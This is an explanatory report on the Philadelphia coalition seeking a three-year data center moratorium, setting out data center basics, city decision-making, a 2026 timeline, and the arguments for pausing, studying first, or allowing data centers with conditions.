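# The "No Data Centers in Philly" campaign and its demand for a three-year data center moratorium

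## Data centers and who decides on them in Philadelphia

No Data Centers in Philly is a coalition of residents and community groups that wants Philadelphia to halt new data centers for three years and write rules for them in the meantime. The coalition took this demand to City Hall on September 14, 2026, with about 100 people, according to WHYY's *Philly protesters demand city leaders prevent data center development* (2026). Mayor Cherelle Parker created a data center task force two days later. City officials know of no current proposal for a large data center inside the city limits, according to WHYY's *Philadelphia residents say they need a moratorium, not a task force* (2026).

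### What a data center is

A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Cloud storage, streaming video and most phone apps depend on data centers. Philadelphia had an early example in ENIAC, a 30-ton computer from the 1940s that filled a 30-by-50-foot room at the University of Pennsylvania, according to WHYY's *Data centers explained*.

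Electricity comes from the grid, at the largest sites through an adjacent substation, and powers servers stacked in tall cabinets called racks. Fiber-optic lines bring in requests and carry out results. Servers do no mechanical work, so nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat, and much of the rest of the building is used to remove it. Some operators cool the equipment with air. Others circulate water, either in a closed loop or in an open one that loses water to evaporation and needs constant refilling. Most sites also keep batteries and backup generators, usually diesel, because even a brief power failure would crash the servers.

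The usual measure of a data center is the power it draws at one moment, in megawatts (MW). One megawatt is roughly the average draw of 800 American homes. Artificial intelligence has increased data centers' power use because its chips run hot and sit close together. Mike Turner is a county supervisor in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. In slides for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Rural Community Action Assembly*, Turner wrote that the power drawn by each rack, or cabinet of computers, had risen from 10–14 kilowatts to 100 or more. A 100-kilowatt rack uses about as much power as 80 homes.

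Amy Boyd, a Philadelphia city planner, reported in July 2026 that data centers use 4% of the nation's electricity and may use 12% by 2035, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Planning Commission considers how — and if — data centers should be built*. WHYY's explainer cites a federal forecast of 12% by 2028, so the pace of growth is uncertain.

### How large is "hyperscale"?

The campaign is mainly worried about hyperscale data centers, the largest class, which companies build for cloud computing and AI. There is no agreed minimum size for the class. *What's going on with AI data centers in Philly?* (Kariuki, 2026), an explainer for the local news site Billy Penn, uses 60,000 square feet. The Inquirer's account of Boyd's research implies about 100,000, since it describes a 25,000-square-foot building as a quarter the size of the smallest hyperscale facility.

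The Federal Reserve Bank's event also included rules of thumb based on power and land as well as floor area. They appear to come from Jim Ladlee of Pennsylvania State University, the first speaker on the program, and do not represent the bank's view.

| Class | Floor area (sq ft) | Power (MW) | Land (acres) | Water (gallons a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge or micro | under 10,000 | under 1 | under 1 | little or none |
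| Enterprise or regional | 10,000–50,000 | 1–10 | 5–15 or more | hundreds to 1,000 or more |
| Cloud | 50,000–200,000 | 10–99 | 10–40 or more | 1,000 or more |
| Hyperscale | 100,000 or more | 100 or more | 100–1,000 or more | 10,000 to over 5 million |

A data center's size can look quite different when measured by floor area than by power. According to Turner's slides, Loudoun County had 53 million square feet of data centers in 2025, and they consumed 5,330 MW, which works out to about 100 watts per square foot. At that density, a 100,000-square-foot building draws only 10 MW, and it takes about a million square feet to reach 100 MW. Newer AI equipment would draw the same power in far less space. Cryptocurrency mines, which the same rules of thumb classify separately, can draw up to 100 MW on fewer than five acres.

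Baltimore and Pennsylvania both use power to set the size thresholds in their data center rules. *Baltimore City Council Passes One-Year Data Center Moratorium* (2026), from the advocacy group Food and Water Watch, reports that the council voted in May 2026 for a one-year halt on data centers of 10 MW or more. Pennsylvania's new state permitting framework starts at 25 MW, according to *Pennsylvania dangles permitting carrot for data centers that bring their own power* (Howland, 2026). Both thresholds are well below the 100 MW in the table, so they cover many facilities that few engineers would call hyperscale.

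### What Philadelphia has now

The city's planners counted eight data centers in Philadelphia in 2026, all small and dating from a time when data centers attracted little controversy. The Inquirer cites the 25,000-square-foot building at 4775 League Island Boulevard in the Navy Yard, a former naval base in South Philadelphia. By the rules of thumb above, it would be an enterprise center drawing perhaps 1 to 10 MW. Another data center operates at 3701 Market Street in University City. The city has no hyperscale facility.

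*New Report Examines Data Centers, Provides Planning Insights for Local Governments*, from the Delaware Valley Regional Planning Commission (DVRPC), reports 20 existing and seven proposed data centers in the wider region as of March 2026. DVRPC's count may use a different definition from the city's.

Some projects outside the city are very large. Amazon is building a 250-acre complex in Bucks County (DuChene, 2026, *Data Center Opponents Stage Halloween Protest at City Hall*). In August, the planning board of Vineland, in South Jersey, approved the second phase of a 300 MW project (WHYY, 2026, *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan*). In Montgomery County, the developer Brian O'Neill withdrew a plan for King of Prussia in October but is still suing to build there. That plan covers 4.6 million square feet, equal to 184 Navy Yard buildings, and he has another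 plan pending for 2 million square feet in Plymouth Township (DuChene, 2026, *Suburban Philadelphians Are Fighting Against Data Centers. Can They Win?*).

### Who holds which power

City Council makes Philadelphia's zoning law, which determines what an owner may build on a given piece of land. Council has 17 members, ten representing districts and seven representing the whole city. An ordinance needs nine votes and then goes to the mayor, who can sign or veto it. Council can override a veto with 12 votes.

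The mayor also runs the city's departments and can direct them by executive order, which is how Parker set up the task force. Its recommendations are to cover possible sites, building placement and size limits, according to PhillyVoice's *Task force to evaluate potential impacts of data centers in Philly* (2026). They would not bind private landowners unless Council made them law.

The Philadelphia City Planning Commission is an advisory body that prepares the city's long-range plan and makes recommendations to Council on zoning bills. It ordinarily reviews a bill after councilmembers introduce it. For example, the commission's *Agenda* (2026) for April 16 lists a bill to rezone land near the Montgomery County line, which three councilmembers had introduced on April 9 and the commission had until May 9 to review. The commission's *Agenda* (2026) for July 16 instead lists Boyd's data center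 research as "Information Only," which means that the commissioners heard it without a bill to vote on.

The Department of Licenses and Inspections (L&I) issues permits. Its staff check projects against the current code and cannot reject one because it is unpopular.

On land-use questions, City Council members normally defer to the member whose district contains the site, a custom known locally as councilmanic prerogative. No statute requires it, but it gives a district member something close to a veto over zoning bills for land in the district.

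Planners have named two sites that could hold a hyperscale data center, and the custom is relevant to both. One is the Bellwether District, the former refinery land in South and Southwest Philadelphia. It is in Kenyatta Johnson's 2nd District, and Johnson is also Council president, so he has a large say in which bills advance. The other, 2600 Grant Avenue, is by the airport in the far Northeast, most of which is in Councilmember Brian O'Neill's 10th District (he is not the King of Prussia developer of the same name). The city owns the Grant Avenue property and could decline to sell or lease it. The custom applies less clearly to a citywide moratorium, which would affect land in all ten districts.

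Johnson's office said on the day of the rally that nobody had introduced legislation or a resolution on data centers, according to 6abc's *Activists rally at City Hall, demand Philadelphia data center moratorium* (2026). Taken literally, that contradicts the Inquirer, which had reported in July that Council had passed two nonbinding resolutions related to the topic. The office may have meant only that no moratorium or zoning bill existed. One of the resolutions, from Councilmember Rue Landau, called for hearings on data centers, which Council had not yet held. Councilmember Isaiah Thomas had held hearings in late 2025 on rising energy costs, with data centers as one suspected cause.

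Several decisions about data centers are outside City Hall's control. PECO, the electric utility for Philadelphia and its suburbs, connects new customers to its wires. PJM operates the regional grid and wholesale power market for all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia. The governor controls state permitting, a power Josh Shapiro used in August 2026. *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) cites reports of more than 100 proposed data centers in the state and describes most proposals as speculative, with no identified user.

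### Moratorium, ban and regulation

A moratorium is a legal halt, with an end date, on approving or building a type of project. It leaves the final decision open, whereas a ban prohibits the projects until lawmakers repeal it. When a Cleveland council committee advanced a three-month moratorium, the committee's chairman said the city was giving neither a firm yes nor a firm no, Signal Cleveland reported.

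Regulation lets a project go ahead if it meets certain conditions. Allentown, about 60 miles north of Philadelphia, chose this approach in August 2026. Its council confined data centers to one industrial district, raised the required setback from 200 feet to 500, and added rules on noise and what happens when a facility closes, according to Food and Water Watch's *Allentown, PA Council Passes Restrictive Data Center Amendments* (2026).

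A city can pass a moratorium first and then adopt bans or siting standards. New Orleans passed a one-year moratorium in January 2026 because its zoning law had no clear definition of a data center. "To ban data centers, you have to define them," the council president said (Axios, *New Orleans City Council moves toward data center ban*, 2026). By July, the city's planning staff had a proposal that would sort data centers by size, prohibit the large and hyperscale classes, and set siting standards for the smaller ones. *Preliminary Staff Report* (Bryan, Lebailleux and colleagues, 2026) recommended approving it.

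A moratorium also needs to define data centers so that officials know which permits to hold back. Seattle's council defined them in its temporary freeze as facilities whose main use is storing and processing digital data, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. In Philadelphia, a petition with more than 2,600 signatures asks for a freeze on any future data center development, according to WHYY. Read literally, that would stop both a hyperscale campus and another building the size of the one in the Navy Yard. A threshold like Baltimore's would probably allow the smaller building.

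### Timeline

Much of the local story concerns the old refinery land. Perrin (2026) traced its history for the news organization Inside Climate News in *Will a data center join the Philadelphia Bellwether District's mix of manufacturers*.

- **2019:** A catastrophic fire shuts the refinery, once the largest on the East Coast, and its owner goes bankrupt.
- **2020:** A deed change opens the land to uses other than energy and chemical production, clearing the way for its sale to the developer HRP Group; a ban on homes, schools and parks stays.
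- **2024:** City Council votes unanimously to extend potential tax breaks for tenants of the site by ten years.
- **October 2025:** HRP applies for a permit for a 1.4-million-square-foot beverage warehouse there, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
- **April 2026:** A briefing reveals that Exelon, PECO's parent company, has presented PJM with a proposal for a large substation to serve a hypothetical data center at the Bellwether District.
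- **July 16, 2026:** City planners present their data center research and name the two candidate sites.
- **August 18, 2026:** Governor Shapiro signs the state order on data centers, which contains no moratorium.
- **September 14, 2026:** No Data Centers in Philly rallies at City Hall for a three-year moratorium.
- **September 16, 2026:** Mayor Parker creates the Data Center Task Force, with recommendations due by June 30, 2027.
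- **Late October 2026:** Coalition members, some in Halloween costume, lobby councilmembers at City Hall.
- **Early December 2026:** News coverage shows no Council vote on a moratorium, and the task force has almost seven months left.

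## The case for a three-year pause

The campaign began among neighbors of the old refinery. Philly Thrive, a Grays Ferry environmental justice group, had fought the refinery for years, and by June 2026 its members were organizing against a possible data center on the same land. They worked with the People's Tech Project, a Philadelphia nonprofit whose organizers had earlier run campaigns on corporate power and policing technology, according to Idealist's directory listing, *People's Tech Project*.

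Nikki Schaffer covered one of their workshops for the June 21 episode of the local radio program *Around the Block*. Participants chose a topic, such as energy costs, air pollution or surveillance, and practiced telling a story about how it had affected them. One parent could afford only one day of daycare a week and could not imagine prices going higher. Organizers planned to take stories like this one to elected officials.

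The opposition had broadened by July 16, when city planners presented their data center research. More than a dozen community groups and other activists objected, and many called for a moratorium like New York State's. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that nobody spoke in favor of data centers.

### The September 14 launch

The coalition introduced itself publicly at the September rally, which Fox 29 covered as a campaign launch in Pileggi's *Philadelphia residents launch 'No Data Centers in Philly' campaign* (2026). WHYY reported that day that about 100 people attended. In late October, DuChene described a "200-some person protest" in Philadelphia Magazine. Neither outlet explained its count, but WHYY's may be more reliable because it was reported the same day.

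The campaign has supporters near both of the sites that planners had named. Speakers at the rally included Sonya Sanders, board president of Philly Thrive, who lives in Grays Ferry near the refinery land, and Shawmar Pitts, the group's managing co-director, who grew up in the same neighborhood. Senia Lopez, who also spoke, lives in Northeast Philadelphia near the Grant Avenue property. Hannah Sassaman represented the People's Tech Project. Having speakers from both areas could matter in a Council whose members usually defer to one another on land in their own districts.

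Philly Thrive and the People's Tech Project are the groups most visible in coverage of the coalition. Make the Road PA, which organizes immigrant and working-class Latino residents, supplied photographs of the coalition's October lobbying day, so it may well be involved too. The Clean Air Council, a Philadelphia environmental group, also wants an immediate moratorium, but WHYY did not describe it as a member.

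### What the coalition wants

Organizers asked for a three-year halt throughout the city. In their quoted statements, they did not specify a minimum size for the data centers it would cover, although the harms they described were those of very large facilities.

Sanders asked for protective rules and a process that lets Philadelphians decide what gets built in their neighborhoods. Sassaman said the city lacked clear rules on where data centers can go and a meaningful process for the residents they would affect, 6abc reported. Pitts wanted "strong guidelines to protect our health, affordability, and quality of life," according to WHYY's *Protest planned Monday at Philadelphia City Hall for data center moratorium*. None of these remarks included a noise limit, a minimum distance from homes or a formula for sharing grid costs. Council would have to settle those details, and councilmembers who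 support "strong guidelines" could still disagree about whether any hyperscale project should be legal.

In their quoted remarks, the organizers also do not explain why the pause should last three years. One possible model is a bill that State Senator Katie Muth introduced on May 29, 2026, which would pause the permitting and development of hyperscale data centers for three years, according to the Bucks County Beacon. It would also stop smaller data centers from expanding into hyperscale ones and restrict construction of the infrastructure that powers them. More than 180 people rallied for the bill in Harrisburg in June, according to Food and Water Watch's *180+ Impacted Residents Rally For Data Center Moratorium in Harrisburg, PA* (2026). The Philadelphia campaign may have taken the three-year period from the bill or chosen it independently.

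Three years is long compared with other cities' pauses. Baltimore and New Orleans each chose one year, and New Orleans had a zoning proposal ready after about six months. If Philadelphia's Council passed a three-year halt in January 2027, it would last until January 2030, two and a half years after the mayor's task force is due to finish. Council might use some of that time for hearings, drafting and votes, and could end the halt early once it had passed permanent rules. The need to write rules does not by itself explain why the halt should last three years instead of one.

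### Why organizers want to act before anyone applies

The case for acting now can be set out in four steps:

1. A large data center imposes costs on its neighbors and on people who pay electric bills.
2. Philadelphia has no rules written specifically for data centers.
3. A developer who applies before such rules exist may be able to build without following them.
4. Council therefore needs to stop new projects before the first application arrives.

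Sassaman told 6abc that data centers could add hundreds or even thousands of dollars to electric bills, warm a neighborhood by 5 to 15 degrees, produce a constant hum and cause heavy pollution from natural gas. 6abc gave no source for the figures. Pitts said data centers raise bills because they need new grid equipment, and the utility passes the cost on to its other customers. Organizers at the June workshop told participants that a large site could use up to five million gallons of water a day.

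These harms depend heavily on a project's design. The cooling system largely determines how much water a data center uses, and a site that runs on grid power may burn fuel only when it tests its backup generators or loses power. Even if only some plausible projects would do serious damage, the city has a reason to decide which projects it will allow before a developer chooses a design.

City planners have confirmed most of the second step. At the July meeting, staff said the zoning code did not specifically regulate data centers and raised the possibility of a law giving them their own category. A data center would still have to meet the city's general rules. Marilyn Howarth, a University of Pennsylvania physician who has long studied contamination at the refinery site, told Perrin that the city's strict air regulations would be a significant obstacle for any data center. The campaign's press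 release said the city had no rules on where data centers can go or on how to protect communities, and the first claim is more accurate than the second.

For the third step, organizers can point to Upper Merion Township, the suburb that includes King of Prussia. Residents there pressed for strict limits on data centers, then learned that the limits did not cover a project whose developer had filed before the law passed, according to DuChene. The township's supervisors unanimously rejected the project in August 2026, and DuChene reported that the developer filed lawsuits in September to force its approval.

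Sassaman made the same point at the rally, saying that without a citywide moratorium, a developer "could break ground today." That exaggerates the risk, because a developer would first need permits. The more realistic risk is that a developer could file an application today and secure the right to build under current law. How much protection an early filing gives depends on Pennsylvania law, including its exceptions.

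If the first three steps are right, the lack of a data center proposal is a reason to act quickly. City officials mention it to reassure residents, but to the campaign it means Council still has time to pass a moratorium that would cover the first project. Alex Bomstein, executive director of the Clean Air Council, warned that under the mayor's plan nobody would introduce data center regulations until fall 2027, WHYY reported. That would leave developers about a year to file under the current code.

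Council could also close that gap by going straight to permanent rules, as Allentown's did. Developers would then have only the drafting period in which to file. The argument for a pause is strongest if good rules would take a long time to write or a developer is likely to apply soon, and weaker if Council could adopt workable rules within a few months.

### The refinery's neighbors

Philly Thrive sees a data center at the Bellwether District as another industrial burden on people who have already lived with one for generations. The refinery dated from the Civil War and polluted nearby Black neighborhoods for more than a century. Pitts told Schaffer that its flame never went out, and that after his mother developed breast cancer, he asked his father why everybody kept getting sick.

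Drexel University researchers found disproportionately high rates of asthma, cancer and heart disease among people living near the refinery, Schaffer reported. These rates alone do not establish how much of the illness the refinery caused, but the campaign's argument about fairness does not depend on knowing that. Additional diesel exhaust poses a greater risk to a community where asthma is already common, whatever the cause.

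Residents also have a more recent grievance. In 2024 the site's owner, HRP Group, announced a $10 million community benefits commitment negotiated with grassroots groups. Philly Thrive, which took part in a parallel negotiation, wanted a more thorough cleanup and a prohibition on harmful construction. It did not sign, and HRP went ahead without its endorsement. "They just wanted to step right over us," Pitts told Perrin. A citywide moratorium would give Philly Thrive a small part of what it sought from HRP by ruling out one kind of construction for three years.

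The worry extends beyond Philly Thrive. Donna Henry directs the Southwest Community Development Corporation and sits on the Bellwether District's Community Advisory Panel. She told Perrin that she had not heard of a data center proposal but would be very concerned about one.

Sassaman said that instead of a data center, people in Grays Ferry want grocery stores and libraries they can reach easily. Rebecca Valentine, a Philly Thrive volunteer, told Schaffer that the contaminated land was not really safe for housing or parks. She hoped for a business that would provide good jobs for people who live nearby without adding to air pollution.

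A data center moratorium would leave the rest of the Bellwether District's zoning in place. That zoning permits "intensive, high-impact uses," so another polluting business could still move in. The refinery's history has little bearing on the Grant Avenue property, so the case for a pause there has to rest on what a data center itself would do.

### Surveillance and corporate power

Some supporters object to what data centers are used for, wherever companies build them. Pitts said the industry "powers surveillance." At the rally, Donna Greenberg of Center City said she was afraid of surveillance as well as pollution and noise. Mike Benson, who came from Williamstown, New Jersey, was mainly worried about what information data centers could collect and how it might be used.

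Phones, cameras and websites gather most of that information, and the concern is that more computing capacity lets companies and police do more with it. Sharmin Hossain, a West Philadelphia resident, made this connection at an August 13 rally outside Senator John Fetterman's office, where protesters wanted him to do more to regulate the AI industry. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* reports that Hossain brought up Flock cameras, which record license plates.

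A Council committee had heard related concerns a year earlier, in October 2025, from Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the power of large technology companies. Finn's *Philadelphia AI Hearing Testimony* (2025) covered surveillance and corporate power. It cited reporting on landlords who use AI to raise rents and research on what customers pay to connect data centers to the grid. On this view, Philadelphians could pay more for electricity to support software that also raises their rent.

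The coalition makes the most sweeping version of this argument in its petition, *Protect Philly from Predatory Data Centers*, hosted on Action Network. It says data centers enrich billionaires who take people's data, surveil Black and brown communities and displace workers. It also argues that tax breaks for these companies divert money from schools, health care and public transit while creating very few jobs.

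These objections call for a different remedy than complaints about noise or bills. A noise limit can make a building quieter, and a utility can charge a data center for the grid equipment it needs, but no setback or cooling standard would address a resident's fear of what the computers are doing. A local halt would do little to prevent surveillance either, because a data center in Virginia or Bucks County can process footage from a camera in Philadelphia. Someone whose main concern is surveillance might still support the moratorium to slow the industry or to refuse to take part in it, and would have little reason to stop opposing data centers once the city had written good zoning rules.

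### A pause or a ban?

The petition, with more than 2,600 signatures, had been online since at least May 2026, months before the rally. Kariuki described it as a request for a pause and WHYY as a request for a freeze, but taken literally, it is a demand for a ban. Signers call on Council to pledge "No data centers in Philadelphia," with no end date, size threshold or mention of writing rules.

The signatures are therefore a better measure of support for a ban than for a three-year pause. Most signers would probably welcome a pause as an improvement on the current situation, but they might not welcome one that ended with Council approving a hyperscale project under strict conditions.

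Organizers' statements at and after the rally are more compatible with that outcome. Sanders wanted residents to decide what gets built, and they could decide to approve a data center. DuChene wrote in October that organizers wanted the city to have time to study the effects before agreeing to any construction. But the campaign is still called No Data Centers in Philly, and none of the organizers quoted in news coverage has said whether the coalition would accept a well-regulated data center after the three years.

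AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, a guide for local campaigns, puts bans and moratoriums under the same heading and presents a temporary halt as a way to gain time for rules that may eventually lead to a ban. The guide is part of the institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), whose list of organizations includes the People's Tech Project, one of the Philadelphia coalition's leading groups. At least one leading group therefore has ties to this strategy, but that does not commit the coalition to it.

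The ambiguity may help the campaign gain supporters, since it can appeal both to people who want strict rules and to people who want no data centers at all. It could hurt the campaign in Council, where a member might support a pause to write rules but not a permanent ban. Opponents could also quote the petition as evidence that the campaign had already decided what the study should conclude. An ordinance with a fixed end date and a deadline for draft rules would answer some of that criticism.

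### After the rally

On the evening of September 29, the coalition held an online orientation, also called a citywide town hall, sponsored by the People's Tech Project. The sign-up form, Action Network's *City Wide Town Hall*, listed six concerns, from which people could choose their top three. Three of the six options were about the technology industry in general: its role in surveillance and incarceration, its role in job losses and its power over elected officials. The others were utility bills, environmental effects and large developments without community input.

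The invitation said that Big Tech wanted to reshape the city with "a massive data center" and promised updates on "this data center in Philly." The public evidence is less definite, since city officials say they know of no such proposal. The petition is more carefully worded, saying that developers will neither confirm nor deny plans for the Bellwether District.

In the last week of October, coalition members went to City Hall to lobby councilmembers and hand out flyers about the financial, environmental, health and surveillance risks of data centers. Some wore Jeff Bezos masks, and others dressed as Rosie the Riveter and a pumpkin. They were still asking for a moratorium six weeks after the mayor created the task force. No later public action by the coalition appears to have made the news by early December.

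## The case for studying first

Two days after the coalition's rally, Mayor Parker announced a Data Center Task Force, offering a study instead of a pause. In an Instagram post, she said the city needed to "understand the facts, identify the right safeguards and fully hear residents' concerns" before considering any major data center proposal, WHYY reported. City officials have said little else in public about why they prefer a study alone, so their argument is less developed than the campaign's, though there is still a reasonable case for studying first.

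No one has yet proposed a large data center in the city. If nobody applies to build one in the next year or so, the city loses little by spending that time on research, and it can then write better rules. The risk of waiting may also be fairly narrow. Outside the two sites that planners named, a developer would have to combine properties and get the zoning changed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and a zoning change takes a Council vote. The city controls the Grant Avenue site, so the privately owned Bellwether District is the main place where a hyperscale project could move forward before the new rules are in place.

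Good rules also need expertise from the different city departments that handle noise, diesel generators, water use, fire safety and tax revenue. Rules copied from another city may not fit. Allentown's 500-foot setback, for example, might be too strict for one Philadelphia site and too weak for another. Council risks a lawsuit if its rules are too strict, and a data center built on bad terms if they are too loose. While no developer has applied, councilmembers can work through these details without being accused of targeting a particular project.

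None of this shows that the city should study without pausing. With no data center proposed, a study seems to have little downside, but so does a moratorium, because a halt that stops no projects loses no jobs or tax revenue. City Hall needs another reason to prefer a study alone. One might be that a three-year halt would deter companies with good projects before the city had decided whether it wanted them. Another is that councilmembers who had voted for a halt might find it politically hard to approve a data center later, whatever the study found. City officials do not appear to have made either argument publicly.

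A moratorium would have to define "data center" with some care, but Seattle's council wrote a definition for an emergency freeze, so the need for one is not much of a reason to wait until next summer.

### The July 16 briefing

The city's research began before the campaign's public launch. On July 16, city planner Amy Boyd presented a "Data Centers Issue Brief" to the Philadelphia City Planning Commission.

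Boyd told the commissioners that staff wanted to be ready when the topic became more pressing in Philadelphia. The research covered data centers' effects on jobs, energy and health, as well as the city's zoning and possible sites. Boyd also reported that data centers are among the ten industries that use the most water in the country.

The public comments were all hostile to data centers. Linnea Bond of Physicians for Social Responsibility Pennsylvania, a health and environmental advocacy group, said that utilities' spending on the grid was leaving people unable to pay their bills, and called this a health problem as well as a financial one. Many speakers expected data centers to run on fossil fuel power. Some were angry that the planners had named a city-owned property as a possible site.

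Octavia Howell, the commission's director, tried to reassure them that the city was not considering the Grant Avenue property for a data center and that nobody had asked it to. Staff had looked for industrial land large enough to attract a developer, Howell said, but "there is no proposal that this research is responding to."

Howell's answer was about what the city knew and was considering. It could not rule out that a developer was making plans privately, which is what worries the campaign.

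The comments are good evidence of organized opposition but a poor measure of citywide opinion, because people who object to something are more likely to attend a planning meeting. Opinion was more mixed in a national survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Policy Center, which found in June and July that 61% of American adults opposed new data centers near them, according to Kariuki. Philadelphians may differ from Americans overall, but if they are similar, a clear majority opposes nearby data centers and a substantial minority is undecided or in favor.

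At the meeting, Commissioner Pat Eiding, who formerly led the Philadelphia AFL-CIO labor federation, thought Boyd's estimate of permanent jobs might be too low. He asked for research on how many hours of maintenance a data center needs. City staff could get the answer by asking operators and unions, and Council would benefit from having it before deciding how much weight to give to jobs.

The separate zoning category that the planners suggested would let Council allow data centers in some industrial districts, prohibit them in others, or require special approval for the largest ones.

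### What the task force will do

Parker's Executive Order 2026-06 creates a ten-member task force. PhillyVoice reported that it is led by representatives of the Office of Sustainability and the Office of Clean and Green, which runs the mayor's neighborhood cleaning programs. At least eight other city departments also have representatives. If each office and department sends one person, city employees fill all ten seats, leaving none for residents, unions, developers or PECO.

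The task force must gather information from community groups as well as experts, which is supposed to give residents a say. That could mean anything from a series of public hearings to a few invited meetings. It is unclear whether the task force's own meetings will be open to the public.

Councilmembers had raised a similar concern a year earlier about a planned committee on the city's use of AI. At a hearing in October 2025, Parker's chief legal counsel, Kristin Bray, said its members would come from departments such as law and information technology. Lawmakers told the administration that they also wanted residents with relevant expertise on the committee, according to Axios (2025). The data center task force also draws its members from city departments, although residents have at least as much at stake in where the city puts a data center as in how city employees use AI.

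*Philadelphia launches data center task force amid concerns over energy and environment* (Scrivens, 2026) lists the task force's subjects as energy, water, health, safety, the environment, jobs and city costs. The task force must also study possible regulations and what happens when a data center closes. Its recommendations on sites, building placement and size limits are due by June 30, 2027. They would be more specific than the rules the coalition's organizers have described in public. If the task force does its job well, Council will have much of what it needs for a zoning bill.

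Some of the work overlaps with Boyd's. The planners have already looked at jobs, energy, health, zoning and sites, so the task force does not have to start from scratch. City finances, safety and closure may need more new research. Nine and a half months is a reasonable time for ten departments to study all of this and consult the public, but the city could probably draft a definition and some basic limits much sooner.

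Coverage of the order mentions no halt on permits while the task force works. Critics also understood that permits could continue, since they responded by asking for a moratorium in the meantime. Anyone who applies before Council changes the city's rules is therefore subject to the existing ones.

A mayor can do more than that without a moratorium. The City of St. Louis' *Mayor Executive Order No. 92* (2025) directed departments to develop a framework for data centers and, until it was ready, to collect additional information from anyone applying to build one. This requirement does not stop a project, but it gives officials early notice of how much power and water the developer wants. Parker could probably add something similar to Philadelphia's permit applications. For now, the state provides some help by reviewing environmental permits for a data center only if the developer has made binding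 commitments and has local approval, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026).

By early December, with more than a quarter of the task force's time gone, news outlets do not appear to have named its members or reported any meetings. City employees may have been working on it without publicity, but residents who were promised a voice "from the start" would have had little way of knowing.

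### What City Council has done

Council had heard about data centers well before the rally. At the October 2025 hearing on AI, Finn testified that Pennsylvania households had paid $491.7 million in 2024 for transmission costs connected with the data center buildout. Councilmember Nicholas O'Rourke, who sat on the committee, had led Council's 2024 ban on software that landlords use to set rents, so at least one member had experience turning a complaint about technology into law.

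The Inquirer reported talk of a moratorium around Council early in 2026, but by mid-July Council had passed only two nonbinding resolutions. One was Rue Landau's call for data center hearings, and the other was apparently connected with Isaiah Thomas's hearings on energy costs.

Council President Kenyatta Johnson's office said on September 14 that nobody had introduced a resolution on the issue, which seems to conflict with Landau's resolution. The office may have meant only that nobody had introduced a moratorium, since it was responding to a rally for one. It also told 6abc that councilmembers were still discussing data centers with the Parker administration.

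On either reading, Council had passed no law that limited data centers, which is the point that would matter most to a developer.

Council was due to return from its summer break on September 17, and no data center bill, hearing or vote appears to have followed by early December. Several local newsrooms were covering the campaign and probably would have reported a moratorium bill, though they could have missed a routine bill. Coalition members were still lobbying for a moratorium in late October, which suggests that Council had not passed one by then.

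The task force gives councilmembers a reason to wait, but its schedule doesn't prevent them from holding the hearings that Landau's resolution called for while it does its research. Hearings would make City Hall's position much stronger. Parker says the city needs to hear residents fully, and Council hearings would let them question officials, utilities and developers in public, whatever the task force decides about its own meetings. Without those hearings, the study would be mostly the work of city employees.

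### Would the rules arrive in time?

Critics object mainly to the task force's schedule, which Alex Bomstein of the Clean Air Council expects to delay regulations until fall 2027. Dozens of people also criticized the plan in comments on Parker's Instagram post. Some called the task force out of touch and wanted an outright ban.

Bomstein's date is realistic if Council waits for the final report. Council usually breaks for the summer in June, and in 2026 it was not due back until mid-September. A report delivered on June 30, 2027 would therefore arrive during the break, and councilmembers could not introduce a bill based on it for another two and a half months.

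Planning Commission review, a committee hearing and a Council vote would take more time, so new rules might not take effect until the end of 2027 or early 2028, well over a year after Parker signed the order.

The city's elections could add to the delay. Voters will choose a mayor and all 17 councilmembers in 2027, with primaries in May, before the report is due. Some councilmembers might be about to leave office when a bill was introduced that fall. If the bill did not pass by the end of the year, the next Council would have to start again.

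The schedule is more flexible than Bomstein's warning suggests. June 30 is a deadline, so the task force could deliver its report early or release some recommendations in the spring. Council could also introduce a bill before the report is finished, starting with the separate zoning category that planners suggested in July, and add limits on size and placement later. Either approach could bring rules into force by the summer of 2027. But both depend on officials moving faster than they have to, and officials have given little public sign so far that they intend to.

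City officials do not appear to have answered Bomstein directly. Parker came closest when she said that the study will happen before the city considers any major proposal. But the mayor does not control when a developer applies. Officials can make the developer wait if a project needs a zoning change or city land, but if existing zoning allows the project, the developer may need only permits.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about how likely an application is before late 2027, and whether current law would let a developer build. A study alone is sensible if an application is unlikely or the city could lawfully hold it back. But if a developer could file next month and secure a right to build at the Bellwether District, the city would be taking a serious risk to avoid a moratorium that might do it little harm.

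The city could also study data centers and pause them at the same time. In Chicago, a working group created by a 2024 ordinance worked on recommendations before Mayor Brandon Johnson set up a task force to turn them into regulations. The task force is also meant to work with Chicago's council on passing a moratorium, according to Inside Climate News' *Chicago Mayor Seeks to Curb Health and Environmental Impacts of Data Centers*. Philadelphia's Council could pass a moratorium through the end of 2027, which would cover the work of the city's own task force and a few months for legislation. That would be about a third as long as the pause the coalition wants and easier to defend as time to write rules.

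## The case for allowing data centers with conditions

The campaign and the mayor both want to delay any decision on a large data center. Governor Josh Shapiro, the state's construction unions and its main business lobby would let companies build now if they accept terms on power, cost and the treatment of neighbors. Nearly all of them have argued this about Pennsylvania as a whole. No union leader, business group or developer appears to have publicly argued for a large data center in Philadelphia.

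Ryan Boyer, who leads Philadelphia's building trades council and was a crucial supporter of Mayor Parker's 2023 campaign, might favor allowing data centers with conditions. Billy Penn (2025) reported that at a business lunch in October 2025, Boyer said he hoped for a new power plant in South Philadelphia. He does not seem to have taken a public position on data centers.

### Unions, business groups and developers

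Rob Bair, president of the Pennsylvania State Building and Construction Trades Council, praised Shapiro's August order on data centers as a "reasonable, measured approach." He said that union members had real concerns about energy costs and the environment, but that the state could protect consumers and still create construction jobs (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply*, 2026). Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions, made much the same point in a later release (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026).

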